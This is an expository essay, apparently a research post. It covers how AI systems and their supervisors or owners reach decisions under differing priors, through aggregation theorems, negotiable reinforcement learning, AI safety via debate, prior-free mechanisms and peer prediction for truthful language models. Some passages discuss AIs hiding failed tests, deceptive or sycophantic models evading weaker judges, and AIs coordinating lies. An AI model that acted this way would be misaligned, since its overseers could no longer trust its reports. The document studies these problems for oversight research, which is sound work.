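So far, the players have agreed on what each observation means, as they do in the theorem that each side expects evidence to bring the other closer to its own view. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that if both sides are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence, they may never agree.

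Suppose the supervisor can simulate a software change as often as she likes, and each run returns either "harmful" or "safe". She thinks the simulator's accuracy is between 79.5% and 80.5%, while the AI thinks it is between 81.5% and 82.5%. Each also allows a 0.1% chance that the simulator is useless, in which case the share of runs that return "harmful" could be anything and doesn't depend on whether the change is harmful. They then run it many times, and 80% of the runs return "harmful".

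| Runs | Supervisor's probability of harm | AI's probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 98.9% |
| 20,000 | 99.99% | 1% |

After 1,000 runs, random variation could easily explain the difference between 80% and 82%, so both conclude that the change is harmful. After 20,000 runs, random variation can no longer explain it. The observed rate matches what the supervisor expected from a working simulator, but the AI now thinks the simulator is useless and returns to its prior.

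Before the first run, the AI and the supervisor are each almost certain that they will learn the truth and just as sure that the other won't. The AI expects a rate close to 82% or 18%, from which it could learn whether the change is harmful. But it expects the supervisor to dismiss either figure as the output of a useless simulator, and she expects the same of the AI.

The supervisor and the AI both expect a report of harm from about 80% of future runs, so their forecasts of the data have merged, which is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's result. They still disagree about whether the change is harmful, and the data alone can't settle that.

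Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model in which the players are certain how to interpret the evidence has a nearby model in which they are almost certain but expect to disagree forever. In their version of the example, one person starts at a probability of 1/3 and the other at 2/3, and their final beliefs differ by at least 1/3 whatever rate they observe.

Whether doubt about the simulator's accuracy removes the disagreement depends on how quickly a player's probabilities fall for rates further from the one it expects. If they fall quickly, as in a bell curve, a rate of 80% is still far more likely under "harmful" than under "safe" for someone who expected 82%, so both players reach the same conclusion. If they fall slowly, as in distributions with "fat tails", a surprising rate is weaker evidence and some disagreement remains, though it may be small. With one such distribution and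 equal priors, players who expect rates of 80% and 82% end up about 0.1 percentage points apart, while players who expect 70% and 90% end up 10 points apart. The extreme result in the table therefore depends on the sharp limits that both players put on the simulator's accuracy.

It can be reasonable to trust evidence less as it accumulates. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who look for nuclear residue in a country. Finding it at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere suggests that the detectors are faulty. A supervisor might similarly trust an AI that passes most of its safety tests, but doubt the tests if it passes every one of 10,000.

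They also prove that if the doubt is small enough, the players will agree for a long time before they diverge, as the supervisor and the AI did after 1,000 runs. A guarantee that needs approximate agreement could hold during this period, but a designer would need to know when it ends.

### Rare disasters

A guarantee is hardest to protect when a bad outcome is both rare and severe. Suppose a successful change has a payoff of 1 and a disaster has a payoff of −5,000. The supervisor puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, so she expects to lose about 4 by approving the change. The AI puts it at 1 in 10,000 and expects to gain about 0.5. Their priors are only 0.0009 apart, but the payoffs span a range of 5,001, so their expected payoffs can differ by at most about 4.5, which is also the actual difference here.

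Shared experience does little to close this kind of gap. Chen, Joslin and Tran argue in *Affine Disagreement and Asset Pricing* that investors are likely to disagree widely about economic disasters, because historical records are short and contain too few examples to measure precisely how often disasters happen or how bad they are.

As with calibration, it would take several thousand changes without a disaster to clearly favour the AI's estimate over the supervisor's. A single disaster would favour hers by 10 to 1, but that evidence would come too late for her to prevent it. In Wachter and Zhu (2019), *Learning with Rare Disasters*, investors likewise raise their estimate of the risk when a disaster happens.

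Discussion may not help much either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Exchanging information and arguments did not change their estimates much, and little of their disagreement came from different predictions about the next few years. If two people expect the same events in the near future, they can't learn from those events which of them is right about the long run.

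Some disasters are rare because the players avoid the situations that could lead to them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that players in a repeated game don't learn what others would do in situations that never arise. A supervisor who never tries to switch the AI off gets no direct evidence about whether it would let her.

Simulated disasters and near misses would give the supervisor and the AI more shared evidence. But the two would also have to agree on how well simulations predict real disasters, and there are few real disasters to check the simulations against. They could therefore watch the same simulations for years, agree on what the next one will show, and still disagree about the real danger.

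## How should an AI act for people who disagree about the facts?

So far the AI has worked for one supervisor. But a hospital board, a family or two governments might share an AI and still disagree about the facts after exchanging all their evidence. The AI must then act for people who expect different results from the same plan.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi proved a theorem about what an agent should maximize on behalf of several people. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the agent does too, and that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. The agent's utility must then be a fixed weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant:

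*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

The proof is short. The agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the people are, so the value it gives a lottery can depend only on their expected utilities. Choosing between two lotteries with a fair coin averages each person's expected utility and also averages the agent's value. The agent's value must therefore be a weighted sum of the people's expected utilities, plus a constant. If the agent also prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

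A lottery in this theorem has the same probabilities for everyone. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that the theorem therefore allows people to differ in what they want but not in what they believe.

### Why one probability can't serve two owners

Suppose an AI has two owners. The first thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, and the second thinks it is 0.1. The AI is considering a plan that affects only the first owner, who will gain 1 if it rains and lose 5 if it doesn't. She expects to gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the second owner doesn't mind, so an AI that respects their preferences should go ahead. But an AI that used its own probability of rain would expect her to gain only if that probability were above 5/6.

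Suppose another plan affects only the second owner, who gains 1 if it stays dry and loses 5 if it rains. He also expects to gain 0.4. But the AI would expect him to gain only if it put the probability of rain below 1/6, and no single probability supports both plans.

Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that this problem is general. If the AI must prefer whatever everyone strictly prefers, the only solutions are forms of dictatorship, in which the AI copies one person's probabilities or utilities. If it must also prefer an option whenever someone strictly prefers it and nobody objects, there is no solution unless people share their probabilities or their utilities. The theorem's technical conditions roughly require that nobody's probabilities or utilities are a combination of the others'.

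The AI therefore has to give up either a single set of probabilities or its respect for unanimous preferences. Mongin notes in a later paper that writers have differed on which to give up.

### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the single set of probabilities but don't require society to follow every unanimous preference. In their example, two men agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer the duel. The men agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler see no reason for society to endorse such a choice.

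One condition requires the AI to be indifferent between two options when everyone else is, but only if everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. The AI meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. The result about probabilities is surprising, because the condition doesn't mention events that people disagree about. The proof begins with an event to which everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The AI must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. The rest of the proof extends this to other events.

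Suppose an AI serves two hospital supervisors who put the probability that a software change is harmful at 10% and 1%. If the AI gives them equal weight, its initial estimate is 5.5%. If the change fails the test described earlier, the supervisors' estimates rise to 50% and 8.3%, and the AI's rises to 34.4%. The AI's estimate is now closer to the first supervisor's because she thought a failure was more likely than the second did. Bayes' rule has raised the weight on her beliefs from 50% to 62.5%, but the weight on her interests stays the same.

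Averaging people's probabilities goes wrong if they have different information. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example with an urn that holds mostly black balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other ball was also white. If both say 10%, every average is 10%, but the observer can infer that both balls were white and the total is certainly even. The two people would realize this too if they heard each other's answers. An AI should therefore help its owners share what they know before it averages their probabilities.

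### Shifting weight to the owner who predicted better

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) instead has the AI evaluate each owner's interests using that owner's own prior, so the AI has no single set of probabilities. It aims for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another.

Suppose the two owners who disagree about rain will also divide a prize worth 1 tomorrow. If the AI always splits it evenly, each gets 0.5. If it gives the whole prize to the first owner when it rains and to the second when it doesn't, each expects 0.9. Both prefer the second policy, even though neither cares about the weather.

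Critch shows how a Pareto-optimal AI must use its observations in general:

1. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two owners' expected utilities, each calculated from that owner's prior. Because the AI can choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex shape.
2. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of the shape. A straight line touches the shape there, and its slope gives weights for which the policy maximizes *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂].
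3. Divide each expectation according to what the AI might observe: E*<sub>i</sub>*[*U<sub>i</sub>*] = Σ*<sub>o</sub>* P*<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) E*<sub>i</sub>*[*U<sub>i</sub>* | *o*].
4. The AI can choose a different action after each observation. Once it has seen *o*, it must therefore maximize *w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*].

The AI now multiplies each owner's weight by the probability their prior gave to what the AI saw. If the owners share a prior, these probabilities are equal and the weights keep the same ratio, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise, the ratio changes as odds do under Bayes' rule. If it rains, equal weights become 9 to 1 in the first owner's favour, so she gets the prize.

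The new weights apply to everything the AI does afterwards. Suppose two hospitals share an AI, and the first expects 10% of software changes to be harmful while the second expects 1%. Each safe change multiplies the second hospital's relative weight by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. If the weights start equal, they reach about 10 to 1 after 24 safe changes and nearly 14,000 to 1 after 100. The first hospital would then lose almost any dispute over shared ambulances because it had been too pessimistic about software.

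Fixed weights can't produce the same results. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27. A robot with fixed weights always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and each then gets 20. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At the boundaries, it is indifferent between two of these choices, but still can't give both an expected value of 27.

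In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) hope that this approach will make shared AI systems more attractive. If two countries can't agree on how a joint system should behave, each may race to build its own and have less time to make it safe.

### What happens to the owner who predicts badly

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea with a simulated agent that moves across a small grid. The agent served two people, called principals. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed moves would fail 20% of the time.

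In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success was 1.25 times as likely under the first principal's beliefs, so by then the ratio of the weights had changed by a factor of about 6 in that principal's favour. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

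The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each step. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal's expectations fell immediately. Desai and colleagues warn that a losing principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. An AI that serves two countries would therefore need some way to hold the loser to the agreement, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

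The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. Critch notes that an AI that serves only one owner is also Pareto optimal. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's priors and have finished learning from them. If one owner has private evidence, the other might offer some control over the AI in return for it.

Owners may also lie about their beliefs, which Critch lists as an unsolved problem. Suppose both owners give rain a probability of 0.9, their weights are equal, and the AI splits the prize whenever it is indifferent. Each gets half the prize. If the second owner claims 0.91, the AI gives him the whole prize when it rains and gives it to the first owner only when it doesn't. Under the prior they actually share, his expected share rises to 0.9 and hers falls to 0.1.

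### Spurious unanimity

The owners who divide the prize according to the weather agree on the policy only because they disagree about the weather. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In Mongin's main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want their traditional way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge. The argument leaves open whether the bridge is a good idea.

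Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this objection into a test. A change passes only if everyone affected prefers it under their own beliefs, and there is at least one probability distribution under which they would all prefer it if they shared that distribution. The weather policy fails because if both owners gave rain the same probability *p*, the first would expect *p* and the second 1 − *p*, which can't both be more than 0.5. Bets like this also reveal the lack of a common prior in the no-trade theorem.

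For the cake, the policy that both people prefer is wasteful by any shared belief:

| Policy | Alice expects, by her prior | Bob expects, by his prior | Total under any shared prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to whoever is right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

Some deals between people with different beliefs can pass the test. Suppose a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but can't afford the risk of funding it herself. An investor who puts the chance at 30% provides $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would still want it if they shared either person's belief.

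The second part of the test depends only on people's utilities, so an AI could apply it without knowing anyone's prior. That makes it harder to manipulate than Critch's weights. But the result can depend on how the AI groups its decisions. The two earlier plans, which each affected one owner, pass separately, because a probability of rain above 5/6 supports the first and one below 1/6 supports the second. Combined into one plan, they fail because no single probability supports both. Another weakness, which Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge, is that adding a state that everyone considers impossible, but in which the change would make them all very happy, can let a bet pass.

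*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who accept the same set of possible priors, because they may reach the same conclusion using different priors within that set.

The argument for settling bets is that the owners chose the policy knowing they disagreed. If the AI refuses to settle them, each owner expects to be worse off, and they may prefer to build separate systems. This argument is stronger for dividing a prize than for running a hospital or a country, where the people who lose out may not be the ones who made the bet. Averaging beliefs and values separately has an advantage for those decisions, because evidence can change which owner's beliefs the AI relies on without making the other owner's interests count for less.

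### What group feedback leaves out

Recent alignment research on serving many people mostly concerns their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises practical, political and foundational objections to combining people's preferences, and notes that technical arguments for doing so usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of the models' answers, mainly aligns models with average preferences and obscures legitimate differences in values.

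Differences in belief cause a further problem, because a rating combines what a person wants with what that person expects to happen. If the two gentlemen rated the duel by their expected utilities, its average rating would be 0.1, and a model trained on the average would recommend it. Averaging their beliefs and values separately gives each man a 50% chance of winning and either result a value of (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the model would advise against the duel. The model can't tell from the ratings alone which calculation to make, so developers would also have to ask raters what they think will happen.

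## Can a guarantee be built without any prior?

An AI that averages its owners' probabilities, or shifts weight towards the owner who predicted better, has to know what each of them believes. Some guarantees avoid this requirement because their proofs don't use anyone's prior. They need something else, such as a judge who answers small questions correctly or a very long record of past decisions, but these substitutes often depend on beliefs too.

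### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

Suppose the hospital supervisor wants to know how many of the 1,024 files in a software change open patients' records, but she has time to read only one file. The first AI says three. It then splits the files into two halves and gives a count for each. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of the two counts is wrong too. The second AI picks a half with a wrong count, the first AI splits that half, and so on. After ten splits a single file remains, and the supervisor reads it to see who was right. If the first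 AI was honest throughout, the second never finds a wrong count and loses. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, which returns 1 if the first AI wins. That AI can force a win on a question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, the first AI can make an opening statement and then, whatever the second AI replies at each turn, continue in a way that ends with *H* deciding for the first AI. Every problem in the class PSPACE has this form. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an extremely long time. Debate can therefore settle questions far too hard for the judge to work out alone.

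The formula contains no probabilities. In a market of competing persuaders, each AI used its own prior to decide whether to speak, but in a debate, whether one side can force a win depends only on the possible moves, as in chess. The theorem holds for every question and every opponent, so it doesn't require a prior over either.

The guarantee from debate does assume that both AIs play perfectly and that the judge can check the last step. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A software change that has failed one test is similar, because neither the supervisor nor the AI can look up whether the change is harmful.

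In an early experiment, two AIs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to recognize it. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The AIs could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them.

### The judge's beliefs

In the original version of debate, an honest AI might need an infeasible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The human must answer only a fixed number of small questions, however long the computation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in the original kind of debate, the number of times the judge must consult the transcript can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's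 length.

The 2023 proofs treat human judgment as a black box that answers any small question. The human's answers may vary at random, in which case the honest side must win more than half the time on every question debated. That probability comes from the human's answers and the random steps of the debate, so it doesn't involve a prior over questions.

But the correct answer to the large question is defined as the one that follows from the black box's answers to the small ones. Suppose the AIs debate whether to approve the change that failed its test, and the answer depends on how common harmful changes are. If the judge says 10% of changes are harmful, the probability that this one is harmful, given the failed test, is 50%, and the correct answer is to block it. If she says 1%, the probability is 8.3%, and the correct answer is to approve it. An honest AI can win either debate, so the theorem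 holds in both cases, but it guarantees only the conclusion that follows from the judge's own beliefs, whether or not they are accurate. Christiano's method of learning a prior from people has the same limit.

### Debate with probability estimates

A dishonest AI can exploit a weakness in debates that break a question into parts. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both AIs can quickly prove that a factor exists, but neither can find one, so the honest AI doesn't know which range to challenge.

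Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two AIs different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the estimator says how likely each combination of true and false parts is. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and the prover earns

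*r<sup>k</sup>* × direction × (outcome − estimate)

Direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it accepted the estimate. The outcome is 1 or 0, drawn at random with the probability implied by the estimator's next set of probabilities. In the last round, the outcome is the human's answer instead. Later rounds matter more because *k* counts down to 0 and *r* is less than 1.

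In the example of the large number, suppose there are ten ranges and a factor lies in exactly one of them. The estimator assigns 100% probability to exactly one part of the claim being false, and gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The whole claim is certainly false, but the estimator can't identify the false part. If the prover picks a part and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, ignoring the multiplier *r<sup>k</sup>*, so on average it gains nothing.

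The guarantee has two main conditions. First, the prover must be able to correctly answer every smaller question that comes up. Second, the argument must be stable, which means that if each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10.

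Under these conditions, in every approximate equilibrium where the prover commits to its strategy first, it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The conditions must hold on almost every question. With a ρ of 4, five levels of parts and an error rate of 5%, each may fail on at most one question in about 410,000. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2<sup>3*q*</sup> when a claim has *q* parts, which is about a billion for ten parts. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit on average. A 2026 revision corrects an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

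The estimator's probabilities have to be good enough that the prover can't distinguish them from the truth, on average over the training questions. They don't have to match the prover's or the human's prior. This condition is similar to the calibration that replaced the prior in agreement protocols, but more demanding, and it has the same weakness. The original theorem held for every question, while this one allows mistakes on some, and one of those mistakes could be a rare disaster. The human's beliefs still enter in the last round.

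### Rules that work whatever the players believe

Economists also have reasons to avoid priors. In 1987, the game theorist Robert Wilson criticized game theory for assuming too much common knowledge, such as one player's probabilities for another's preferences, and hoped that game theorists would learn to assume less. Economists now use the term "Wilson doctrine" for the principle that the rules of auctions and other institutions shouldn't depend on details the designer can't know.

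*Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) asks which rules make honest reporting an equilibrium whatever the players believe about each other. For a large class of problems, these are the rules under which honesty is each player's best choice in every possible case, as long as the others are honest. The off-switch argument has a similar form. Whatever its prior, the AI never does worse by waiting for a supervisor who knows what an action is worth to her.

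An example shows what is lost by using such rules. Suppose two hospital departments want the same maintenance slot. The slot is worth between 0 and 1 to each department, and only that department knows its value. The slot goes to the department that reports the higher value, and the hospital must decide how much each pays.

With a common prior, the hospital could use a type of rule that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed in 1979. If both departments consider all values equally likely, each pays the other half the square of its own report. A department that values the slot at *v* and reports *r* wins with probability *r*, so apart from what it receives, it expects

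*v* × *r* − *r*²/2

This is highest when *r* equals *v*, so a department does best by reporting its true value, and all the money stays with the two departments. But suppose one department believes that high values are more common, so that a report of *r* wins with probability *r*². It now expects a payoff of *vr*² − *r*²/2. If its value is 0.6, this payoff keeps rising with *r*, so it reports 1 and may take the slot from a department that values it at 0.9.

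The hospital could instead make the winner pay what the loser reported. Exaggerating then changes the result only if the department wins a slot for more than it is worth to it, and understating only if the department loses a slot worth more than the price. Honesty is therefore best whatever each department believes about the other. However, the payment can't go to the loser, who would then have a reason to exaggerate. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the slot is worth 2/3 to the winner on average and the payment averages 1/3, so the departments give up half the benefit.

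Doing without a prior can be much more restrictive when players have private information that matters to one another. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues proved in 2006 that if this information has several dimensions, the only deterministic rules that work without a prior are typically those that ignore every report. This result may apply to a supervisor and an AI that each know many relevant facts.

### Learning in place of beliefs

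Players who face the same kind of decision many times can learn from the results instead of relying on priors. The usual measure of success is regret, the difference per round between what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned and what the player earned. Suppose 10 of 100 software changes are harmful, and the supervisor earns 1 for approving a good change and loses 4 for approving a harmful one. The best fixed choice, approving them all, would have earned her 90 − 40 = 50. If she earned 45, her regret is 0.05 per change.

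*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) applies this to a principal, who sets a policy each round, and an agent, who responds to it. For example, a hospital might offer an AI company a contract, and the company then decides how carefully its AI will check software. Both sides learn the true state after each round. Neither side needs a prior, and the states can follow any sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. The principal's regret takes into account how the agent would have responded to any alternative policy used in the comparison.

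The guarantee benefits the principal, which in Camara and colleagues' main example is a drug company designing trials to persuade a regulator. If an AI designed the tests its supervisor uses, the AI would be the principal and the guarantee would benefit it.

The principal makes a calibrated forecast of the state for its own use and chooses a policy as though that forecast were a common prior. The policy leaves a margin for an agent whose response is slightly suboptimal. The policy depends on past states but not on the agent's past behaviour, so the agent can't get a better policy later by misbehaving.

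No such method works for every possible agent, because an agent might respond to an early mistake by behaving badly forever. The agent must therefore also have low regret, both overall and for each combination of policy and action. Across the occasions when it took a given action under a given policy, no other action should have done noticeably better. For the supervisor, this means no more than about 20% of the changes she approved after a given test result were harmful, since otherwise she should have blocked them. She can start with a badly wrong prior only if she learns from her record.

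An agent who knows more than the principal can meet this standard and still use its knowledge selectively, in ways that hurt the principal. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) rules this out by assuming "no secret information", which means that across rounds where the principal offers the same policy and recommendation, the agent's choices must look unrelated to the state. This assumption is hard to accept for an AI, which is often useful because it knows more than the human. One theorem by Camara and colleagues allows a better-informed agent, but the principal's regret may then never disappear. The remaining regret is at most the gap between the principal's best and worst results over everything the agent might know.

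If the assumptions hold, the principal's regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Camara and colleagues' general bound requires about 10<sup>24</sup> rounds to bring regret down to 0.1 with two states, and each further state multiplies that number by 10<sup>16</sup>. Collina and colleagues greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Their forecasts need to be right on average only over rounds that lead to the same policy and expected response, so the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Their method also avoids policies that leave the agent almost indifferent, as the prosecutor's best investigation left the judge.

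Their bound on regret falls in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/8</sup> for contracts that pay a fixed share of the value produced, and *T*<sup>−1/10</sup> for persuasion with two states. Again ignoring constants, the bound reaches 0.1 after 100 million rounds in the first case and 10 billion in the second. A hospital with 500 software changes a year would need 200,000 years to reach 100 million rounds. An automated system making 1,000 decisions a second would need about 28 hours, if it learned the results as quickly. These figures are for the worst possible sequences. Learning could be much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

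### Honest reports when nobody can check the truth

Learning from results is impossible if nobody ever finds out what was true. Peer prediction avoids this problem by rewarding an answer for how well it predicts other people's answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the classic version in 2005. It needs a common prior that the designer knows, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains.

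Suppose two AIs run separate copies of the hospital test on the same change. The table gives the probability that the first AI assigns to a failure in the second AI's test.

| First AI's prior for harm | Before its own test | After its own test fails | After its own test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 11% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

The designer assumes the 10% prior. If the first AI reports a failure, the designer forecasts a 50% chance that the second will too, and if it reports a pass, 11%. The first AI's reward depends on how accurate that forecast turns out to be. An AI that shares the designer's prior does best by reporting honestly. But an AI with a 1% prior that saw a failure puts the chance at 16.7%, which is much closer to 11% than to 50%. Under the usual logarithmic score, it expects −0.47 from reporting a pass and −0.69 from reporting the failure, so it reports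 a pass.

The same problem can arise in training, where the true frequencies take the place of the AI's beliefs. If only 1% of changes are harmful but the designer assumes 10%, training will reward an AI for hiding failed tests.

*Peer Prediction Without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) removed the need for a common prior. In one version, each AI would forecast the other's test result twice, before and after seeing its own. The designer rewards both forecasts for accuracy and infers the AI's own result from whether its forecast rose or fell. After a failure in its own test, the AI with the 1% prior raises its forecast of a failure in the other's from 10.8% to 16.7%, so the designer records a failure without knowing the AI's prior. The method requires each AI to make its first forecast before seeing its own result, and to believe that a failure in its own test makes a failure in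 the other's more likely.

Another method, Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) notes that people must share a prior, though the designer doesn't need to know it. People who share a prior expect their own answer to be more common than others predict, because holding it is evidence that it is common. If their priors differ, someone might instead expect an answer they don't hold to be more common than others predict.

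Even with a common prior, honesty may not be the only equilibrium. If every AI called a failure a pass and a pass a failure, their reports would predict each other just as well. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of methods that don't require knowledge of the prior can't reward honesty strictly more than every such relabelling.

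### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have recently used these methods to train and test language models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards each model for how much its answers reveal about the other models' answers over many questions. Honest answers earn the most when the other models are honest, but relabelled answers earn the same. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. Its theory assumes that all respondents share one prior.

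Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, called an expert, to make the forecasts. One model's answer earns a score based on how much it helps the expert predict another model's answer:

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its honesty with 120,000 pairs of answers that peer prediction had scored high and low. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In other tests, judge models did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

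Their first theorem says that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all the models and experts share a prior. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and their second theorem drops it. The priors may differ if all of them come from the same population and the numbers of participants and experts, *n* and *m*, are large enough:

*m*, *n* ≥ (16(*I*₀ + *L*₀) ÷ ε) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀) ÷ ε + |*A*| ÷ δ)

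Here *I*₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, *L*₀ limits how much the priors differ, |*A*| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose half of the AIs and experts in the hospital example start at 10% and half at 1%. If everyone started at 10%, an honest report would earn about 0.06 on average, so a useful ε might be 0.01. With a δ of 5%, the formula requires about 13,000 participants and as many experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so this theorem doesn't explain its success.

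The second theorem's guarantee of honesty also applies only before a participant knows its own prior. A participant that knows its prior is low may still gain by lying, however large the pool. In the mixed population, the experts' average forecast of a second failure is 33% after a report of failure and 11% after a report of a pass. An AI that started at 1% and saw a failure puts the chance of a second failure at 16.7%, but it still expects a higher score for reporting a pass.

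Neither theorem covers AIs that coordinate their lies. Honest answers can also be wrong, and if most of the AIs learned the same mistake from similar training data, peer prediction will reward them for repeating it.
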